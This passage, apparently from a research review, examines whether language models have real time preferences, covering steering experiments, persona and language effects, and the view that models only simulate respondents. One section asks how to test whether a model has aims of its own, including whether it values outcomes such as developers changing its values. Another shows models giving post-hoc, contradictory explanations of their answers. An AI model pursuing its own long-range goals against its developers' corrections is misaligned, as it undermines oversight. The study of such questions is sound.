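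This shows that the direction can influence the choice. It is harder to tell whether the direction represents a preference, because it may represent time horizons in general. Similarly, someone who has just read about the next century may give long-term advice without having become more patient.

Several findings favour the broader reading. Layer 24 was also active in a task where the model only had to classify time horizons. Mráz and Shenk found that moderately steering Qwen3-32B along their own long-term direction improved the common-sense quality of its travel plans, and steering it the opposite way reduced that quality. Planning a trip requires keeping track of several days but doesn't require being willing to wait for money.

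The same direction had a large effect on choices about money, though the researchers had built it from answers that weren't about discounting. At one layer, the strongest push toward the short term made Qwen3-32B refuse 100 times the money after ten years, while the strongest push toward the long term made it accept less than 1.8 times the money, a return of about 6 percent a year. So the model's choices about money draw on something it also uses elsewhere. But for the preference to be stable, its level without steering must also stay constant, and steering experiments don't measure that.

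Researchers could measure a model's time preference without altering its activations. They could word the same offer in twenty ways and record the activations each time along the direction thought to represent patience. If the model has a stable preference, the values should be similar across wordings and should predict its choices. Researchers could also add the direction to the activations while the model estimates how long a bridge takes to build. If the estimates get longer, the direction represents more than patience.

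Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, identified a direction that separates cautious from risk-seeking answers and orders a model's choices between lotteries. Pushing a model towards risk-seeking lowered its discount rate, making it more patient, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. In people, the correlation is the opposite, and those who are more cautious tend to be more patient.

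They conclude that the models have learned a link between risk and patience. A simpler possibility is that the models treat a later payment as a gamble because it may never arrive. A model that is less averse to risk would then be more willing to wait, even if its preference about delay were the same. Repeating the experiment with guaranteed payments would test this, because the effect should shrink if doubt about payment causes it.

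Cook and colleagues had a similar problem in the job search. They used control vectors, which also steer a model by changing its activations. They built one set for patience and another for risk tolerance, and saw no clear difference in how well the two sets worked. A risk vector moved Phi 4's β over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3. If the risk and patience vectors have much the same effect on β, then β may not be a time preference in the strict sense.

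### From patience to a model's own aims

Even if a model passed all four tests, with a δ near 60 percent in every format, role and language, safety researchers would still want to know whether it places any value on what happens after its task ends. They couldn't learn this from the discount rate, which only describes how value shrinks with delay, because an outcome that has no value to the model even without a delay has none at any discount rate.

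Over the weeks after a task, the rates also imply little difference between models. With a k of 0.0016, an outcome a month away keeps 95 percent of its value. With the δ of 183 percent that made GPT-4 look very impatient in Goli and Singh's experiment, it would still keep 92 percent. With the β of 0.8 from the job search, it would keep about 0.1 percent. The estimate therefore depends far more on which task the researcher trusts than on a model's questionnaire score.

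A stable discount rate for hypothetical money does not by itself show that a model has an aim of its own. The answers would have to express what the model values, rather than what suits a user or a character it is playing. The rate would also have to apply to outcomes other than money, such as whether a project succeeds or whether developers change the model's values. *Utility Engineering* includes such outcomes, so researchers could attach dates to them and check whether the same rate fits.

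The model would also have to act on the preference when doing so means giving something up. A model that chooses a payment "in a year" favours an outcome that would arrive after its task is over, but the choice is hypothetical. The open-ended questions in *Utility Engineering* come closer to action, though a model also gives nothing up by naming a painting to save. The link between preferences and behaviour remains disputed, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a paper called *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

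A direct test would give a software agent a limited number of steps and let it use some on work that is useful only after its task ends, such as notes for whoever takes over the code in a month or a year. Steps used this way would lower its score on the current task. If models with lower measured discount rates gave up more of their score, and gave up less when the benefit came later, the questionnaire would have predicted real behaviour. Even then, the model might only be acting as the conscientious assistant it was trained to be. To show an aim of its own, it would have to pursue a later outcome that neither its instructions nor its training called for.

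A steep discount rate is no reassurance that a model won't pursue distant goals. The model could answer questions about money as an impatient person would and still work towards a distant goal in a task unrelated to money.

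## Evidence for simulation of a respondent

A language model predicts how a passage continues, so it is likely to answer a survey question as the person taking the survey would. Some researchers therefore think that a discount rate fitted to a model's answers describes an imagined respondent, and that the model has no time preference of its own.

### The simulation view

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the philosophical version of this view. Each conversation with a chat assistant starts with hidden text that introduces a character, usually a helpful AI, and the model continues the conversation as that character would. The user can later turn the character into a different one, deliberately or by accident.

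Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks with it, but a model doesn't settle on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They think the same is true of the model's own role, with every character that fits the conversation so far remaining possible. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down", and that the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals.

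Social scientists use the same idea as a research method. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call language models "implicit computational models of humans". The training text contains people bargaining, shopping and complaining about prices, along with most published social science. They stress that a model doesn't just return the average of this text. One trained on random numbers between 0 and 1 reported by millions of people would return numbers across that range, not 0.5 every time.

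Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate voters. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in a large US election survey, covering things like race, age, ideology and party, and had GPT-3 complete the sentence saying how that person had voted. In symbols,

P(vote) = sum over backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The survey supplies realistic proportions of each backstory, so the model only has to get the distribution of answers for each backstory right. GPT-3's votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in three elections. The correlation was almost perfect for strong partisans, but only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 for independents who leaned towards neither party. GPT-3 therefore did best when the backstory made the vote easy to guess. A prompt that offers a survey participant 1000 tokens now or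 1500 in a year contains very little information about which the participant would choose.

Neither team needs to claim that models have no preferences. Their method works if the answers match people's, whatever produces them.

### Three explanations for the same answer

When a model takes the sooner payment, "it was only simulating" can mean two things. The model may be answering as the person the prompt implies, such as someone who takes surveys for money. Or it may be playing the assistant character its developers trained, which has its own default attitudes to money and waiting. It may also not be representing a chooser at all, just following surface cues such as the position of an option or the size of a numeral.

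The three explanations predict different reactions to a change in the prompt.

| Change | Simulated person | Assistant character | Surface cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both amounts are ten times as large | More patience, as in people | Little change, because the return is the same | Depends on the numerals, so $100 and 10,000 cents can get different answers |
| A new persona | The rate moves to that of the people described | Some of the assistant's attitude remains | Changes if a word in the persona points to an option |
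| A new language | The rate resembles that of the language's speakers | Little change | Changes with the translation |
| A new format or option order | Shifts like those in people | Little change | Large shifts, often by position |

The results on amounts weakly support the idea that models simulate a human respondent. Models became more patient with larger sums, as people do, but they didn't show the decimal effect. A model answering as an assistant could also treat small sums differently, because a few dollars aren't worth a user's trouble. GPT-3.5 chose to wait equally often at 5 and 200 percent interest, so it doesn't resemble any single human respondent.

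Personas give the clearest evidence that the models simulate people. In the marshmallow game, the model gave in far more readily as a child than as an adult, although the prompt didn't say that children are impatient. The heroin persona is harder to interpret. On the questionnaire, both Qwen models stayed more patient in this role than Kirby's comparison group. This could mean that the assistant's attitude persisted under the persona, or that the models didn't know how steeply people discount. The models' indifference to location on the price list is weak evidence against simulation because the stakes were tiny.

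The language results don't fit well with either a simulated person or an assistant character. GPT-4 chose to wait about six times as often in Malay as in Russian, which is too large a difference for one assistant with one attitude to waiting. But if models were simulating a speaker of the prompt's language, prompts in Chinese should have brought their answers closer to those of real respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing, and they made the match worse.

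A change in answers between languages can also be a sign of good simulation. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 various political personas and asked how fair it is for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. When they translated the question into ten other languages, the "liberal" persona became more tolerant of price rises than the "moderate" one. Horton and colleagues suggest that the political labels may mean something different outside English. In French, for example, *libéral* often describes a supporter of free markets, so a more tolerant answer would suit the persona.

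The effect of option order is the best evidence that surface cues affect the models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever payment was listed second, which hardly any human respondent would do.

No single explanation fits all of these results, and one model can behave in more than one way. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for example, chose by position mainly when the question included a deadline. Perhaps the model chooses by position when it can't predict what a sensible respondent would choose.

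*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that could help distinguish simulating people from following surface cues. It told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that are worth the same but that people treat differently. Some prompts added that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. This reveals nothing about which currency people like, since 28 is more than 26. A model that reasons about people should ignore it, while one that follows cues may start to favour Tanas.

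Researchers could adapt this to time preferences by telling a model that people chose $80 in a month over $50 in two months. Anyone would make that choice, however patient they were, so if the model then took the sooner payment more often in ordinary questions, it would be copying the link between "chose" and the earlier date.

### How closely models match people

A model that simulates people should make choices like theirs. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which life in each pair of life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. GPT-5.4 and people also placed similar values on several features of a life, a category that includes income, longevity and working conditions.

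It is easier than it sounds for a model to agree with a random person more often than another person does, because the other person is only reporting their own taste. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer life A to life B. Two people picked at random agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. If every pair of stories split people 70 to 30, a model would do better than another person by picking the majority's choice in more than 70 percent of pairs.

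The result is still impressive, because it means that GPT-5.4 can predict fairly well what most Americans want from life. It doesn't show that the model can predict what a particular person wants, or reproduce the preferences of the 30 percent who disagree. It also doesn't show whether the model is simulating a person or playing an assistant character, since developers could have trained an assistant whose tastes are close to those of most people. Researchers could extend the method to time preference with two life stories that have the same total income, earned mostly before age 40 in one and mostly after 40 in the other.

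Models match people less well in some simpler tasks. Horton and colleagues had four models choose how to divide money between themselves and another player, in games that the economists Charness and Rabin had run with people. Without a persona, the models' choices differed quite a lot from people's, even though the original results were almost certainly in their training data. Each model was consistent with itself, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximise the total payout, while Llama 3 70B's choices were more selfish.

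This pattern fits models answering as assistant characters better than models simulating people. If all four models were simulating the participants in a well-known experiment, their answers should have been closer to one another and to those of the participants.

The same models could make human-like choices when given personas, though they didn't do so by default. Horton and colleagues created personas that cared only about the total payoff, only about fairness or only about their own payoff, and mixed them in the proportions that best matched the human choices. In a new set of games, the mixture's squared error was about half that of the models without personas (0.094 against 0.182).

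Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Models stated the sure amount they valued as much as a gamble. People typically overweight small chances of winning, and so do weaker models. More capable models mostly named the gamble's average payoff, even when the prompt described them as average at maths. These models showed the human pattern most clearly when the prompt told them they were very bad at maths. The respondent they simulate by default is evidently better at arithmetic than the average person.

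### Right direction, wrong size

A model that reproduces a human effect may still exaggerate it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) repeated an experiment in which people read a news-style argument about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, and then rated federal spending in five areas. The replication used 400 simulated respondents per argument, each with an age, gender, race, education, ideology and party.

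Reading an argument moved people's ratings on its own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It moved the simulated respondents' ratings by 0.64 with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and 0.45 with Google's Gemma 4. But the effects with Qwen3.8 followed the human pattern of which arguments moved which ratings, with a correlation of 0.85. Personas with more individual opinions reduced the effects to between 0.39 and 0.48 for Qwen3.8 and to 0.31 for Gemma 4, still at least three times the human figure.

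These arguments had nothing to do with delay, so the exaggeration may not carry over to payment choices. If it did, and a change in wording raised people's yearly discount rate (δ) from 50 to 55 percent, an effect 6.4 times as large would raise a model's from 50 to 82 percent. Someone using the model to predict how people would react to the wording would get the direction right but greatly overstate the size of the effect.

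Simulated respondents also match their assigned labels more closely than real people do. In Bang and colleagues' surveys, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in people's answers. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest OpenAI model they tested, so better models don't necessarily produce more varied respondents. A simulated group of heroin patients might likewise be too uniform, even if its average discount rate were right.

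Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that simulated national averages for the European Social Survey were unrelated to the real ones until the prompt named the country, which raised the median correlation from −0.03 to 0.52. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quick and a slow way of generating simulated respondents with GPT-5.4, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the real ones.

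These studies support a limited version of the simulation view. Models contain a lot of information about what people choose and can use it when the prompt requires it. But their answers without a persona are often unlike those of ordinary people, and adding a persona can produce a caricature.

### Asking a model where its answer came from

The appendix to *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* contains the conversations in which DeepSeek and other models explained their answers to the price list.

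DeepSeek switched to the later 20 cents at question 7, where the sooner option is 14 cents. Its first explanation was that it would prefer to wait at that point. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it was an AI without preferences and had estimated where people usually switch. "I simulated what a likely human response would be," it wrote. When it got the list again, it switched at question 5. Its explanation was that both answers are in the normal human range.

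The two answers imply different discount rates, with δ above 14,000 percent a year for a switch at question 7 and below 5,000 percent for a switch at question 5. Qwen3 moved its switch from question 5 to question 4 and also described its answers as simulated. Gemini first defended its switch at question 6 as a "personal valuation", then called it a hypothetical example.

DeepSeek's explanation is weak evidence of how it produced its answer. The prompt had demanded only a number, so the model had no written reasoning to look back on. It could have composed the explanation from the visible conversation, as any other reader could. Researchers could check this by editing the conversation, as Goli and Singh did to make GPT agree to take part in their survey. If they changed DeepSeek's 7 to a 3 and it explained the 3 just as fluently, its explanation wouldn't be a report of what had happened.

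The calculations in the explanations are also wrong. DeepSeek describes the step from 14 to 20 cents as an increase of about 30 percent, when it is 43 percent. Grok, which switched at question 2, explains its choice with a formula that discounts the later payment by three weeks and the sooner one by one week, a gap of two weeks instead of the actual three. These calculations may still have produced the answers, but they look more like justifications written afterwards.

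DeepSeek also gave two incompatible accounts, one in which it had a preference and one in which it did not. The second came after a question that invited it to talk about itself, and developers train assistants to deny having preferences when asked such questions. Believing only the second account because it fits the simulation view would be arbitrary. The view itself gives a reason to doubt that account, because if everything a model writes is role play, "I simulated a human" is what a knowledgeable AI character would be expected to say.

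### From changing answers to no preference

The case against a real time preference in language models can be set out in four premises.

1. A model's choices change with the wording, persona, language and format, even when the payments stay the same.
2. A real preference would not change in this way.
3. A system trained to continue text can only be producing its answers by simulating a respondent.
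4. The preferences of a simulated respondent don't belong to the model.

If all four are true, the model has no time preference and only simulates one.

The choices do change, but some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, are much steadier than others. Changes of persona also shouldn't be used in the argument, because a model asked for the choice a child would make should give that choice.

The second premise is too strict, because it would imply that people have no time preferences. Their measured discount rates also change with the question, yet psychologists still treat patience as a trait. A more plausible premise is that a preference has to explain a good part of the choices across different prompts. Many of the models might fail even this weaker test, but we would need measurements across several formats to find out, and the answer could differ from model to model.

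Training a model to continue text also doesn't show that it simulates a respondent. A model trained on text that contains sums can learn to add, and the answers it writes then come from adding. Similarly, a model trained on text about choices could learn to weigh amounts against delays. Defenders of the simulation view can reply that 7 + 5 is 12 for everyone, whereas a discount rate must belong to someone. That reply is fair, but it relies on the fourth premise.

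The "only simulation" explanation has two other problems. First, Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss models before developers train them to be assistants. That training rewards some answers over others and may create preferences that were not in the original data. Second, a model that picks the second option regardless of its content isn't convincingly simulating anyone.

### Could a simulated character have a stable preference?

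Even if the fourth premise is true, it may not settle much. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has preferences, but they accept that a character can appear to have them if the model plays it convincingly. Suppose a developer trains a model to play the same assistant in nearly every conversation, and this assistant discounts at 60 percent a year however the question is worded. The assistant would pass the tests for a stable time preference even though the model is simulating it, so both sides would be right.

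For many purposes, it wouldn't matter whether the preference belonged to the model or to a character it was playing. An assistant that manages someone's savings will make the same decisions whether it has a δ of 60 percent or faithfully plays a character who does. Shanahan and colleagues similarly concede that when a model can send email or use the web, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does starts to look "a little moot".

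One sentence in the prompt can make the model answer as an impatient child instead of as the assistant, so a time preference measured in the assistant would be stable only while the model played that role. Someone who thinks a preference must belong to whatever stays the same across all roles will still say that the model has none. Choice experiments can show whether the default assistant is one character with a steady discount rate or a different character each time, but they can't settle what counts as the owner of a preference.

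Researchers could borrow from the game of twenty questions and put a whole price list to the same model in each of a hundred fresh conversations, then fit a separate δ to each conversation. If the model settles on a new character every time, its answers within each conversation should be consistent, but the discount rates should vary widely between conversations. If it always plays the same character, the rates should be close together. The researchers would also have to vary the wording, because a model with little randomness repeats itself when the prompt is identical.

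Asking one question per conversation, as Goli and Singh did, hides this difference. If GPT-3.5 played someone with a δ below 5 percent in 22 of 100 conversations and someone with a δ above 200 percent in the other 78, it would choose the later payment 22 percent of the time at every interest rate offered. Its actual choices matched this pattern almost exactly. They could therefore come from a mixture of respondents who each have a clear preference, rather than from one respondent who ignores the interest rate.

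Such a mixture can't fully explain GPT-3.5's answers, because the model also picked the smaller of two sums on the same date about a quarter of the time, which neither character would do. For newer models, the evidence for a steady default character is stronger when they divide money than when they choose whether to wait for it. Horton and colleagues found that each model divided money consistently, but on the price list GPT-4o's answers were scattered and Grok-3's stayed the same whatever the instruction.
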